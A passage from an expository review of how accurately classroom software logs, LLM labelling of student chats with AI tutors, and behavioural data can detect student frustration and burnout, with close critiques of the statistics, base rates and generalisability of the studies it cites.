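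The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the detector's errors are independent from clip to clip. A student who always reads slowly may trigger false alarms all year, and collecting more of that student's clips will not cancel them out. The same problem affects whole classes. Suppose a teacher encourages students to read every hint, and this raises the false-alarm rate from 32.5% to 36%. If the students are frustrated 5% of the time, the detector will flag about 38% of their clips, the same share as in a class that is frustrated 15% of the time and has the original false-alarm rate.

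Averaging therefore works best when the detector's errors are likely to be the same on both sides of the comparison. If the same students work through two similar exercises in the same software and one exercise produces far more flags, that exercise is worth reviewing. Comparing two schools is much riskier, because a difference in how the schools use the tutor can look like a difference in frustration.

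### Have detectors become more accurate?

Early research on students' emotions relied heavily on laboratory sensors, but researchers also tried to detect emotions without them. In 2008, D'Mello and colleagues published detectors that used records from AutoTutor, a program that taught through conversation in ordinary language long before LLM tutors. These early detectors were only moderately better than chance.

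In 2012, Baker and colleagues used classroom observations to build detectors for Cognitive Tutor Algebra, Carnegie Learning's rule-based algebra tutor. According to Morais and colleagues, they computed 232 features but had fewer than 1,000 labels, from no more than 93 students. Pardos and colleagues (2014) then built detectors for ASSISTments using data from 229 students, and Botelho and colleagues (2017) built theirs using more than 7,000 labels from 646 students. Botelho and colleagues also switched to neural networks that can use the order of a student's actions, and AUCs for some affective states came close to 0.8.

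This was a clear improvement on the 2008 detectors, though it depends partly on the statistic used. Harrison, Wixon and colleagues note in *Sensor-Free Predictive Models of Affect in an Online Learning Environment* that AUC and kappa gave conflicting results in that work, as they did in their own. A detector that ranks moments well has a high AUC, but its kappa can still be low if its threshold is in the wrong place.

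Detectors have not obviously improved since then. Nasiar and colleagues describe their AUCs of 0.65 to 0.74 as comparable to those of detectors published in 2014 and 2018. *Predicting Learners' State of Mind from Cross-Contextual Educational Log Data* (2025) reports a best AUC of 0.697 for changes in learners' state of mind, and lists the detection rate for students with problems among the things that still need work. These numbers can't be compared directly, because the studies used different software, students and labels, and tried to detect different things. Morais and colleagues call for a shared database of logs and labels, which would let researchers test old and new methods on the same data.

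Progress has probably been slow partly because labels are scarce. The studies in the review that reported their label counts used about 2,300 labels on average, excluding one unusually large dataset. At a base rate of 5%, that is about 115 examples of frustration. The disagreement between observers and students in *Says Who?* suggests that the labels also contain errors, which a better algorithm can't correct.

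Some newer models have not been compared with fresh labels. *DASKT* (2025) describes a model that simulates students' emotions to predict whether they will answer the next exercise correctly. The paper compared the simulated emotions with the output of an older detector on a public ASSISTments dataset, and the two agreed on frustration for 78% of the exercises. The new model can therefore largely reproduce the older detector's output, but if that detector raises many false alarms, the new model could agree with it by raising the same ones.

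Logs have still been a reasonable choice, since sensors have often done no better. Paquette and colleagues compared the two with 119 cadets at the United States Military Academy, who played the game vMedic while a Microsoft Kinect, a camera that tracks the body, recorded their posture. The posture detectors were only slightly better than chance, even though they used features that had worked in other studies, and the detectors based on the game's logs did better. The researchers also had to remove readings where the Kinect had sometimes tracked observers walking behind the cadets. Only 32 of the 755 observations made during the game were of frustrated cadets, so both kinds of detector had few examples of frustration to learn from.

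### When logs fail to predict frustration

Detectors trained on observers' judgements may not predict students' own reports. Harrison and colleagues studied 85 eighth-graders in Massachusetts who used MathSpring, a mathematics tutor, in four hour-long sessions. About every five minutes, the software asked students to rate one of four feelings, including frustration, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The researchers tried to predict the ratings from four features of the preceding few minutes: changes of topic, average hints per problem, the percentage of problems answered correctly, and interventions by the software.

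They predicted interest fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 for whether a student was at least somewhat interested. The equivalent figure for frustration was 0.53, barely better than guessing. For separating students who reported any frustration from those who reported none, the AUC was 0.39. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model tended to rank students in the wrong order, probably because it learned a pattern from one set of students that did not hold in the next.

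This shows that a model that works for one feeling may fail for another, even with the same students and software. It doesn't show that logs contain no information about felt frustration, because the model had only four features and at most 129 ratings of frustration to learn from, each covering several minutes during which a student's feelings could have changed more than once. The model also differed from the MATHia detector in so many ways that one can't attribute the gap between 0.53 and 0.74 to the use of self-reports alone.

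The study also shows how hard it is to guess what a click means. The researchers had expected frustrated students to change topics, but students who changed topics more often tended to report less frustration, probably because MathSpring moved students on when they had mastered a topic, so many changes were signs of success. Hints, perhaps the most intuitive sign of frustration, had only a weak positive relationship with it.

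### Transfer to other students

Most developers would like to train a detector once and use it everywhere, but this works only if the same actions go with the same feelings in students they have never observed. Evidence on this is limited. Of the 19 studies that Morais and colleagues reviewed, only seven discussed how well the detectors would apply to other kinds of students, and 16 drew on students in the United States.

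*Population Validity for Educational Data Mining Models* (2014), by Ocumpaugh, Baker, Gowda and the ASSISTments developers Neil and Cristina Heffernan, reports the best-known negative result. They trained affect detectors on urban, suburban or rural students who used ASSISTments, and found that a detector trained on one group did not work properly on the others. A detector was usable with a group only if its training data included students from that group. All the students were learning mathematics with the same software, so differences in subject or software design could not explain the failure.

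Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019), in *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*, found, more encouragingly, that detectors trained on one group of students worked about as well on others. They used a full school year of data from 69,174 students on Algebra Nation, an online mathematics platform, and grouped the students by how they used the platform and by demographic characteristics. A detector trained for a specific group had only a small advantage over one trained on everybody.

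The two results probably differ mainly because the studies used different amounts of data. In simulations, Jensen and colleagues found that models were unstable when the training sample was smaller than 1,500, which made it difficult to judge whether they transferred. An unstable model picks up accidental patterns in its training data, and those patterns don't hold in a new group, even if students there express frustration in the same way. Most of the detectors trained on classroom observations used data from only a few hundred students, so some that appeared not to transfer may never have learned anything general.

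The choice of features may also have affected how well the detectors generalised. *Time to Scale* (Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello, 2019), which used the same Algebra Nation data, deliberately chose generic features of students' interaction with the platform so that its detectors would generalise. Detectors for tutoring systems often use much more specific features, such as how many hint levels a student opens before answering. These may be more informative in the classes where researchers collected the data, but they also depend more on local habits. If rural teachers in the ASSISTments study assigned different problems or had different rules about hints, the detector could have failed for that reason, and not because rural students show frustration differently.

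The labels also differed. The ASSISTments detectors were trained on observers' codes, while the Algebra Nation detectors were trained on 133,966 student reports of 18 states, about two per student, to predict how strongly students felt each state. Observers who visit a handful of schools may judge students slightly differently at each one, which would make transfer between schools look worse. Ratings from tens of thousands of students are noisy, but the noise is not tied to a particular observer or school.

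Finally, a detector can transfer well without being accurate, if it performs as poorly in new groups as in the group it was trained on. Jensen and colleagues found that detectors performed "similarly well" across groups, but this does not establish that they performed well enough for any particular use.

A school considering a detector should therefore ask how it was trained. If the developers used a few hundred students in two or three schools, the ASSISTments result is the better guide, and the school should assume that the detector will not work on its own students until someone has tested it there. The Algebra Nation result, from 69,000 students, is a reason for optimism about detectors trained on very large and varied samples. So far, training at that scale has relied on students' own reports, because nobody has observed that many students.

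### Differences between groups in the same school

Nasiar and colleagues tested for differences on a smaller scale, among students in the same school district. They essentially asked students to complete the sentence "I am..." up to 20 times, then grouped them by what they chose to mention rather than by official categories such as race. Some mentioned their gender or nationality. Others described themselves as learners ("good at math", "don't like school") or by how they treat people ("kind").

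The AUC for frustration was 0.71 for boys and 0.64 for girls. It was 0.79 for students who mentioned a particular West African nationality and 0.76 for those who mentioned another racial or national identity. The largest differences were in the newer categories. The AUC was 0.94 for students with a negative view of themselves as learners, compared with 0.74 for those with a positive view. It was 0.56 for students who described themselves as kind or respectful, compared with 0.75 for those who said nothing about how they treat people.

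These figures are striking but very uncertain. Only ten students had a negative view of themselves as learners. The observers made about five observations per student, and about 5% were of frustration, so this group probably had only two or three frustrated moments. If there were three, a middling score for one of them instead of a high one would have lowered the AUC from 0.94 to about 0.79. The paper also reports analysing 95 students, but its counts for most of the categories add up to 183, so it is unclear how many students contributed to each result.

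Whether the frustration detector worked better for boys or girls also depends on the statistic. It scored slightly higher for boys on AUC, but higher for girls on weighted F1 (0.93 against 0.82). F1 combines precision and recall, and weighted F1 averages the scores for frustrated moments and other moments in proportion to how common each is. If the girls were frustrated less often, their weighted F1 would be higher simply because moments without frustration are easy to classify correctly.

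Nasiar and colleagues sensibly treat such differences as signals of which groups to study in larger samples, rather than as definitive evidence of bias. The results make a good case for looking beyond official categories, since a student's confidence in mathematics could plausibly affect both how they feel when stuck and what they click next. A school can't use them, however, to identify which of its students the detector will work poorly for.

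### Transfer over time and to redesigned software

A detector may also become less accurate over time with the same students. *Temporal Generalizability of Face-Based Affect Detection in Noisy Classroom Environments* (Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues, 2015) tested this using webcam recordings of 137 eighth- and ninth-graders who played a physics game twice, three days apart. Detectors trained on one day and tested on different students on the other day had an AUC of 0.631 for frustration, compared with 0.643 when trained and tested on the same day. Physiological measures, such as skin conductance, had transferred much less well between days in earlier research.

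AUC dropped only slightly, but frustration also became less common, which matters more in practice because it lowers a detector's precision. Observers coded frustration in 16.4% of observations on the first day and 11.3% on the second, perhaps because students had got better at the game. Under the equal-variance model, a detector with an AUC of 0.631 and a halfway threshold would have a precision of about 22% on the first day and 16% on the second. A detector trained in the first week of a difficult topic could lose precision in the same way by the end of term.

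Three days is also a short interval, and these detectors used faces. Log-based detectors have been tested over a longer period, but the evidence is less direct. Bosch and colleagues report that Pardos and colleagues trained detectors on ASSISTments data from 2010 and applied them to logs from two school years between 2004 and 2006. In both years, students did better on a standardised test if the detectors classed them as concentrating more (correlations of 0.45 and 0.26) and worse if the detectors classed them as more bored (−0.12 and −0.28). Bosch and colleagues give no figures for frustration.

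The consistent direction of these correlations is encouraging, but nobody labelled the students' emotions in 2004–2006. A detector that relies on errors and hints could predict test scores in any year, even if it no longer detected boredom or concentration, because students who make more errors tend to do worse on tests.

Changes to the software threaten a detector more than the passage of time does, because the software determines what the features mean. Some features can't transfer at all. For example, the vMedic detectors used the simulated casualty's blood volume and whether the player was under cover, which have no equivalent in an algebra tutor. Morais and colleagues describe results on moving detectors to other learning environments as still preliminary, but they report that Hutt and colleagues successfully applied models trained on some content to other content within the same platform.

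A change to the tutor's design can also alter what a feature measures. In MathSpring, the hint button flashed after a student's first wrong answer to a problem, and an animated character offered encouragement after the second. The number of these interventions was the strongest positive predictor of frustration in one of the models that Harrison and colleagues built. If the designers made the character speak after the first wrong answer as well, the count would rise for everyone who made a mistake. A detector that relied on the count would then detect more frustration even if students felt no different. Harrison and colleagues warn that the feature is useful only for MathSpring until researchers better understand how such interventions affect students' feelings.

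Commercial tutors change often, and few users would know if an update had changed a feature the detector uses. A sudden jump in the share of flagged clips after an update is a useful warning, but a stable share does not prove that the detector still works, because false alarms could have replaced correct flags.

The only sure check is to collect new labels. The 830 observations for MATHia took up to 20 seconds each, or less than five hours of watching in total, plus the time to train the observers. A school or developer could repeat that after each major redesign. With about 42 observations of frustration, such a check would show if a detector's AUC had fallen from 0.74 to chance, but it could easily miss a fall to 0.68. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many observations, or nearly 20 hours of watching.

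## Reading frustration from conversations with an LLM tutor

Researchers have to guess why a student clicks through four hints, but a student who types "I've tried this five times and I hate it" states the frustration directly. LLM tutors store such messages, and researchers can have a language model label the emotion in each one without first training it on classroom observations. This makes it cheap to label a whole semester of chats, but also easy to publish the labels without checking them.

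### What students put into words

Students sometimes say outright how they feel, or complain about the exercise or the tutor. They also rephrase questions they have already asked, which suggests that the first answer didn't help.

Repeated questions are probably the easiest of these to label consistently. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label confusion in StudyChat, a public collection of 16,851 exchanges between undergraduates and an LLM tutor. It counts students as confused if they repeat a question, rephrase it or make the same error again. Anyone can check for these by looking at the previous message, without guessing what the student felt.

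However, this definition counts only repeated questions or errors as confusion. The first message of a chat is therefore never labelled confused, even if a student opens with "I'm completely lost", while a student who calmly asks again to check an answer is. The label does not show that the student felt confused, let alone frustrated.

Labels that depend on the student's attitude are more open to interpretation. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, studied 659 chats with a discrete mathematics LLM tutor that gave hints and withheld answers. One language model labelled how students responded to the hints, and a second suggested improvements to the labelling instructions. Under the original instructions, "I don't know" was a possible sign of frustration, but the two human coders consistently treated it as engagement, because a student who admits confusion is still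 taking part. When the researchers changed the instructions to match, kappa for this type of label rose from 0.64 to 0.73.

Under the new rules, "I don't know where to start" counts as engagement, while "I don't know, can you just explain it?" counts as a demand for more direct help because it contains the word "just". A student could be equally frustrated while typing either. The change brought the model closer to the coders' view of confusion, which may or may not match how the students felt.

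Chen and colleagues also show how much tuning can inflate a model's scores. Across all label types, kappa reached 0.91 to 0.93 on the chats used to improve the instructions, but at most 0.78 on chats held back from that process.

### What the text leaves out

The most frustrated students may type nothing. If a student closes the window in frustration, the log ends with the tutor's last answer, just as it does when that answer solved the problem.

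Students may also express less emotion because they are writing to a machine. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions by text, one supposedly with a human and the other with an AI, though the same person wrote the tutor's messages in both. Nine students said afterwards that they had been more sociable with the "human", and eight said they had made direct, specific requests to the "AI". But 14 noticed no difference in their own behaviour, and five felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human". One of these five said that an AI wouldn't judge their mistakes. Some students may therefore admit more readily to an AI that they are stuck, while showing less of how they feel about it. This evidence comes from students' recollections in interviews, not from analysing emotion in their messages.

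Much of what programming students send is code or error messages rather than prose. PyTutor's logs contain more code snippets than conversational turns. A pasted error message may include words such as "fatal" and "failed", which a model could wrongly count as signs of frustration.

Language models can also misinterpret very short messages. *CS-Guide* uses a language model to read computing students' journal entries and suggest support. According to *CS-Guide* (2025), the model occasionally interpreted an entry as brief as "no challenges" as a sign of trouble with work-life balance or the move to college.

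Tone is also hard to judge from text. "Great, another error" is probably sarcastic, but "great, thanks" may not be. Annotators labelling transcripts of young people's talk for *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026) needed intonation and the speaker's intent to tell some remarks apart, and language models did even worse. Students writing in a second language may sound curt without meaning to, or may not know how to complain politely, so say nothing. The PyTutor study can't show how often this happens, because all its participants worked in English.

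### How three models rated PyTutor's students

Zhang and colleagues had three language models (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) rate all 16,986 turns in the PyTutor chats, using the same instructions. For each turn, each model named up to five emotions in its own words and ranked them. It also rated valence (how pleasant the feeling is), arousal (how energetic it is) and how much the turn helped the student learn, each from 1 to 9.

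The researchers first averaged each model's ratings, giving more weight to emotions higher on that model's list. For a list of three emotions, the weights were 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The researchers then averaged the results across the three models.

The merged emotion label was the one that the most models listed. If labels tied, the one with the higher valence was used, and any remaining tie went to the label that came first alphabetically.

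This rule probably undercounts frustration. Suppose a student writes "why does this STILL not work", and all three models list frustration first and confusion second. As the paper defines it, the count ignores the order of each list, so both labels get three votes. The formula then compares the average valence of the whole turn, which is the same for both labels, so "confusion" wins because it comes first alphabetically. If the researchers instead calculated a separate valence for each label, the less unpleasant one would win, probably confusion again. Frustration would lose a tie to curiosity in the same way.

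Letting the models choose their own words could also split votes for the same emotion. If one model lists "frustration", another "annoyance" and the third "irritation", each label gets one vote, and the paper describes no step for grouping synonyms. It also doesn't report how often ties occurred, so the size of any undercount of frustration is unknown.

### What the 8.62% means

Frustration was the merged label for 736 student turns (8.62%). Neutral was the most common label, at 45.8%, followed by confusion at 22.15% and curiosity at 15.83%. Anxiety made up 0.41%. The count and percentage for frustration imply a total of about 8,500 student turns, so the 16,986 turns that the paper at one point describes as students' turns must include the tutor's replies.

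The 8.62% is not directly comparable with the roughly 5% that BROMP observers typically record. Observers sample students throughout a lesson, while students write to a tutor mostly when they want help. A student who works happily for half an hour and then sends two annoyed messages would be counted as frustrated in 100% of their turns.

More importantly, nobody knows how many of the 736 labels are correct. If researchers knew the models' recall and their false-alarm rate (the share of turns without frustration that the models wrongly label as frustrated), they could correct the figure:

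true share = (labelled share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If recall were 80% and the false-alarm rate 8%, the true share would be (8.62 − 8) / (80 − 8), or about 0.9%. If recall were 40% and the false-alarm rate 2%, it would be about 17%. Both pairs of error rates are plausible for a hard labelling task, so the 736 labels are consistent with frustration being very rare or quite common.

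Narrowing this down would require labels from people, which Zhang and colleagues did not have. They name this as their study's most important limitation, call their scores "proxies", and prohibit using them in high-stakes decisions without human review. Another large study, *AI in the Wild* (2026), which analyses college students' chats with generative AI, also uses labels from a language model without measuring how well they agree with human labels.

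Zhang and colleagues overstate how positive the students' general mood was. They call the median valence of 5 mildly positive, but 5 is the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 9. The middle half of the ratings ran from 4 to 5, so about three-quarters of turns were neutral or slightly negative. They also write that students "typically report" mildly positive affect, although the ratings were inferred by models rather than reported by students.

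### Do negative moods pass quickly?

Zhang and colleagues also studied how students' moods change during a chat. They divided student turns into thirds by valence, labelled these negative, neutral and positive, and calculated how often students moved from one to another.

| Current turn | Next turn negative | Next turn neutral | Next turn positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 49% | 22% | 29% |
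| Neutral | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| Positive | 22% | 21% | 57% |

Students in the negative band left it 51% of the time from one turn to the next, so a negative spell lasted about 1.96 turns on average (1 / 0.51). The researchers conclude that negative emotions often resolve quickly. For comparison, if a third of turns were negative and the turns came in random order, the average spell would last 1.5 turns.

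These figures are weak evidence of recovery. Because the turns are divided into thirds, about a third count as negative however students feel. Most ratings are close to 5, so a tiny change in wording could move a student from one band to the next. The negative band contains about four times as many turns as were labelled as frustration, so frustration could last longer or shorter than the table suggests.

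The calculation also leaves out students who gave up, because the last turn of a session has no next turn. Across the 1,486 sessions, this removes about one student turn in six. If frustrated students are more likely than others to log off, the table will overstate how often they cheer up.

### Agreement among models is weak evidence of accuracy

Zhang and colleagues used three models to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. This works if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model gives the right yes-or-no label 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote will still be right only 80% of the time, even though the models always agree.

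In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested how far agreement can be trusted, using newer models from the same three companies. They studied reasoning errors rather than emotion, using 100 excerpts from transcripts of online mathematics lessons taught to schoolchildren by human tutors. Two researchers classified why each student had gone wrong, for example because of a calculation slip or a gap in understanding, or marked the excerpt as impossible to diagnose. They disagreed on 29 excerpts and settled these by discussion, without seeing the models' answers.

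| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers, before discussion | 0.588 |
| Each model with the researchers' final labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| The models' majority vote with the researchers' final labels | 0.568 |
| The models with one another | 0.755 to 0.781 |

The models agreed with one another much more than with the researchers, and taking a majority vote didn't help. They all tended to diagnose a gap in understanding. The researchers judged 21 excerpts impossible to diagnose, but each model labelled only nine or ten that way. One of the 21 broke off in the middle of a student's calculation, yet all three models diagnosed a gap in understanding. Another model, run with maximum reasoning, did no better, scoring 0.594.

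The two researchers agreed with each other at only 0.588, so people can't diagnose these errors consistently from a transcript either. Some of the models' "mistakes" may be reasonable readings, which is a good reason not to treat the researchers' labels as the truth. But this doesn't make the models' agreement with one another any better as evidence. All three had the same instructions and worked examples, and probably learned from much of the same text, so they could agree for reasons unrelated to the student.

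The kappas can't be applied to PyTutor, because rating emotions is a different task and the models were older. The problem of shared errors still applies, because PyTutor's three raters also followed identical instructions. If all of them rate a blunt message as frustrated, or a polite one as content, merging their ratings would preserve the mistake. The tendency to avoid answering "can't tell" may matter even more for emotion, because many messages contain no sign of feeling. "Neutral" is not a good substitute, because a student who pastes in 20 lines of code and nothing else could be in any mood.

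### Comparing the models with people's own reports

A few studies compare emotions inferred from text with what the writers reported. The largest, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), is by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab and covers ChatGPT users in general, not students. The researchers used a language model to check conversations for 25 kinds of emotional cue, including signs of loneliness, dependence and affection towards the chatbot, but did not focus on frustration.

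The researchers could compare the results with survey answers for about 400 users. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional cues. The researchers also ran a four-week trial that 981 people completed. Participants who reported being lonelier at the start generally produced more cues, as did those who socialised less. Participants' initial reports of emotional dependence or problematic use showed no similar pattern, even though the model was used to detect signs of both.

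This is reasonable evidence that conversations contain some information about how lonely people are, at least on average. It is much weaker evidence that a single message shows how its writer feels. The survey asked about users' general view of ChatGPT, not how they felt during a particular chat. It was also voluntary, and the analysis covered only English conversations. Phang and colleagues describe their classifiers as a source of descriptive statistics, not a precise account of individual interactions.

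They also point out that false alarms accumulate when whole conversations are labelled. In the trial, a conversation counted as containing a cue if any of its messages did. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, and independent errors, a conversation with 50 messages would have a 39% chance of at least one. A tutor that reported "frustrated at some point in this session" would have the same problem, and would raise the most false alarms about the students who wrote the most.

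Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, made a more direct comparison. They collected 729 posts from 123 social media users in the United States, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed, or marked it as neutral. Five language models and several human annotators then labelled the same posts. Agreement between these labels and the writers' own, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

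The models found 50% of the emotions that the writers had marked, compared with 29% for human annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the writer, and 24% for annotators who differed from the writer in at least two of these. But the models' precision was only 0.38, so most of the emotions they named were ones that the writer had not marked. Here too, the models' labels could match one another fairly well, and generally better than the human annotators' labels did, but still often differ from the writer's.

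Emotions may be easier to recognise in these social media posts than in a student's question about a Python loop, because more than half of the posts included images and people often post to share a feeling. The writers also labelled posts that were up to a year old, and they marked what each post expressed, which may not be exactly what they felt. Still, the study gives little reason to expect that a model could accurately identify a student's frustration from a sentence or two.

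### A test with learners

In *MathBuddy*, Kar, Böss and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this with students. Their tutor, also called MathBuddy, estimates from a learner's messages and webcam whether their mood is positive, neutral or negative, and adjusts its replies accordingly. Thirty people aged 15 to 55 used it for short mathematics sessions. Each participant then reviewed the labels it had given their own messages and corrected any that were wrong.

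The system's labels matched the participants' 60% of the time. It caught 98% of the messages that participants considered negative, but only 57% of its negative labels were correct. These figures and the results for the other moods imply that the system labelled more than four-fifths of messages negative, while participants considered about half negative. Labelling every message negative would have been right about 49% of the time, so 60% is only a modest improvement.

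The negative labels also came entirely from participants' faces. The part of the system that read text could choose only engagement, boredom or neutral, so it couldn't label frustration, and it found no boredom in any of the study's 460 messages. The comparison may also overstate the system's accuracy, because participants started from its labels, and anyone who didn't correct a wrong one would have counted as agreeing with it.

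Kar and colleagues conclude that text and faces may not provide enough information, and suggest adding speech. However, current voice models may not help much with detecting mild frustration. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) reports tests of eight models that process speech directly. Seven detected strong, acted anger. None reported mild frustration in a voice unless the words also expressed frustration, although the researchers found traces of it in the internal activity of the two models they could inspect. The mildly frustrated voices were synthetic, so real students might sound different.

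Cameras could in principle help detect frustration in students who type nothing. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (Feng, Fleig and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM tutors gave more empathetic replies when they received a description of the student's facial movements. But the students were simulated by another language model and paired with videos of people imitating expressions, so the experiment tested whether tutors can respond to facial expressions, not whether those expressions show that a student is frustrated. Simulated students are also a poor test of frustration in text because, as *TutorCaseBench* (2026) notes, they rarely express it.

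A direct test with real students would be fairly easy to run. An LLM tutor could ask "How frustrated are you right now?" after one message in seven, chosen at random, and researchers could compare the answers with a model's labels for the same messages. With as many messages as PyTutor received, this would produce about 1,200 answers if everyone responded. If students reported frustration as often as the models detected it, about 100 of those answers would report frustration, enough to estimate a model's recall to within roughly ten percentage points. The median PyTutor user sent about eight messages, so would typically see the question once. The test would still miss students who left before the question appeared.

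## Whether interaction data can reveal burnout

To estimate burnout from interaction data, a developer has to assume that the tutor records each student for long enough to distinguish burnout from passing frustration, that burned-out students use the tutor in a recognisable way, and that students with other problems use it differently.

Suppose a student works with an AI tutor four evenings a week in September, but in November logs in once a week, late at night, and gives one-word answers. Burnout would explain the change, but so would depression, a new part-time job, a dull module or exams in other subjects.

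To test whether interaction data can reveal burnout, researchers could give students a burnout inventory and check whether their logs predict the scores. Nobody seems to have published such a test for an AI tutor. Yeskuatov and colleagues review earlier attempts to detect burnout with machine learning. The models they describe used questionnaires, social media posts, wearable sensors or hospital software, not logs from a tutor or course platform. The most likely exception for course platforms is *Exploring an online learning burnout assessment model based on learning behavior data* (2024), which concerns online learning in general. The remaining evidence comes from studies that measured something close to burnout in students, or that measured burnout itself but in other people or with other kinds of data.

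### Short records

The median PyTutor user had only one session, so at least half of the 261 students have no later session to compare with their first. If half had one session each, the rest averaged about ten of the 1,486 sessions each over two semesters. A researcher could look for gradual changes in those heavier users, but would be studying only the students who kept coming back.

Some researchers avoid the problem of duration by applying the word "burnout" to brief states. *A Study on Real-time Early Warning and Adaptive Intervention* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.91 for recognising burnout in online learners. The system analyses facial expressions and posture on video to find students who look confused, fatigued or bored. All three states can pass within a lesson, so the score is not evidence that the system can detect burnout.

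### Students who leave no data

A student who stops using the tutor leaves no clicks, hints or messages to analyse, and burned-out students may be especially likely to stop. Yeskuatov and colleagues cite research linking burnout to absence and dropping out. *Student Burnout and Educational Dropout*, a meta-analysis by Madigan and Glandorf (2026), reviews the evidence on dropping out.

In a hypothetical year group of 100 students, 20 are burned out. Ten of those 20 stop using the tutor, as do eight of the other 80. That leaves 82 active users, of whom ten are burned out. Even a detector that classified every active user correctly would report a burnout rate of 12%, when the true rate is 20%. If five more burned-out students then left, the reported rate would fall to 6%, and a dashboard would show an improvement even though the tutor had lost more of the students who most needed help.

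A developer could treat inactivity as a warning sign. But students also stop using a tutor because they have finished the course or prefer another chatbot, so somebody would have to check how many inactive students are burned out. *A machine learning approach to behavioral signals of burnout* (Atılgan Sarıdoğan, Erkal and colleagues, 2026) similarly used days of absence as a proxy for burnout among 190 employees in accounting and data jobs. None of the data came from a burnout questionnaire, so the study can't show whether the absent employees were burned out.

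Their models did not predict absence either. R² measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for. The best model had an R² of −0.62, so guessing the average for everybody would have been more accurate. The dataset also lists at least one employee's age as −51.

People missing from the logs may also be missing from the questionnaires researchers would use to test a detector. Tawfik, Shanafelt and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Health Record Use Patterns Among Well-Being Survey Responders and Nonresponders*, studied 477 primary care physicians whose employer surveyed them about burnout in 2019 and 2020. Physicians who always answered had a median of 567 messages in the record system in the month before their latest survey, compared with about 70 for those who never answered. The logs predicted survey response (AUC 0.88) much better than burnout (AUC 0.63).

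Their model predicted a burnout rate of 52% among physicians who did not answer, compared with 28% observed among those who did. The 52% is uncertain because the model was weak and nobody could check its predictions for the physicians who did not answer. Some of them may have logged little work because they were part-time or on leave. But if burned-out students also avoid both the tutor and the questionnaire, researchers will test their detector mainly on students who are coping and learn little about how well it works for the rest.

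### Enthusiasm or overload

Heavy use is ambiguous too. Two students may each spend 15 hours a week on a programming tutor, one because the project is fascinating and the other because they can't keep up with the course in less time. Knowing how much of the work was optional, or whether each exercise took longer than the last, might help tell them apart, but researchers would need burnout scores to check whether it does.

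The closest evidence on heavy use comes from research on depression. *Behavioral and Performance Indicators of Depression and Anxiety in Electronic Learning Systems* analysed the logs of 97 computer engineering students in Iran who used Moodle, a course platform, in one of two courses. In the smaller course, students with moderate or severe depression symptoms spent 65% more total time in sessions than the others, and their project marks were, if anything, slightly higher. A system that flagged only falling activity or marks would have missed these students.

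The extra time may include hours when students weren't studying, because the researchers started a new session only after a gap of more than eight hours. The PyTutor researchers used 60 minutes. Under the eight-hour rule, a student who logged off at 1 a.m. and returned at 8 a.m. would still be in the same session, and its length would include seven hours of sleep. The longest session averaged about 19 hours for students with more symptoms and 11 hours for the others, so these figures must include long breaks. They may partly reflect late nights and early starts.

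Night-time activity was also related to depression symptoms in opposite ways in the two courses. In the smaller course, students with more symptoms averaged 60 logged events between midnight and 6 a.m., compared with 26 for the others. In the larger course, students with more symptoms tended to be less active at night. A detector trained on the smaller course would therefore have linked night work to depression, which would have been wrong in the larger course.

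The researchers attribute the reversal to differences between the courses, such as their workload and the students' year of study. That is plausible, but with 37 students in one course and 60 in the other, chance could also have produced the reversal. They tested many measures of behaviour, but their correction for multiple testing covered only 25 comparisons, all already significant. In that situation, the method they used can't make any result non-significant. The correction should also have included the non-significant comparisons they report, of which there are at least six.

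Models of this kind can work less well in a new course, even when they predict something much easier to verify than burnout, such as marks. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) used weekly logs from three theoretical computer science courses at two universities to identify students at risk of doing badly. Early prediction worked within a course, but the researchers advise caution about using a model in another course, particularly one with a different share of at-risk students. The algorithm that was most accurate on the original data was not the one that transferred best. A university can check predictions about marks at the end of term, but to check a burnout detector in a new course, it would have to give students the questionnaire that the detector was supposed to replace.

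### Burnout, depression, workload and loss of interest

A score might track burnout only because burned-out people are often depressed. Dehghan and Ashrafi (2026), in *Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning*, investigated this using questionnaires from 886 medical students at the University of Lausanne, with no log data. Their model predicted students' scores from their answers about themselves, such as age, weekly study hours, satisfaction with their health and general tendency to feel anxious.

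The model had an R² of 0.41 for a score that combined burnout and depression, and 0.30 for one that used only the three burnout scales. The researchers then calculated how much of each student's burnout could be predicted from their depression score, subtracted it, and retrained the model on what was left. The R² fell to 0.016, which means the model could predict almost none of the variation in burnout that was unrelated to depression.

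This does not show that burnout is just depression. Exhaustion is part of both, so the subtraction also removes some real burnout, and better predictors might have predicted the remainder more accurately. But without this check, the original model would have looked convincing. Its R² for the combined score was 0.49 among 701 students from other faculties, higher than among the medical students. Dehghan and Ashrafi argue that it transferred well because anxiety and depression questionnaires overlap in the same way everywhere.

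The predictions were also too imprecise to use for individual students. On a scale from 0 to 100, the range meant to contain a student's true combined score 90% of the time was 35 points wide. A student with a predicted score of 40 could plausibly have had a true score anywhere from 22 to 58.

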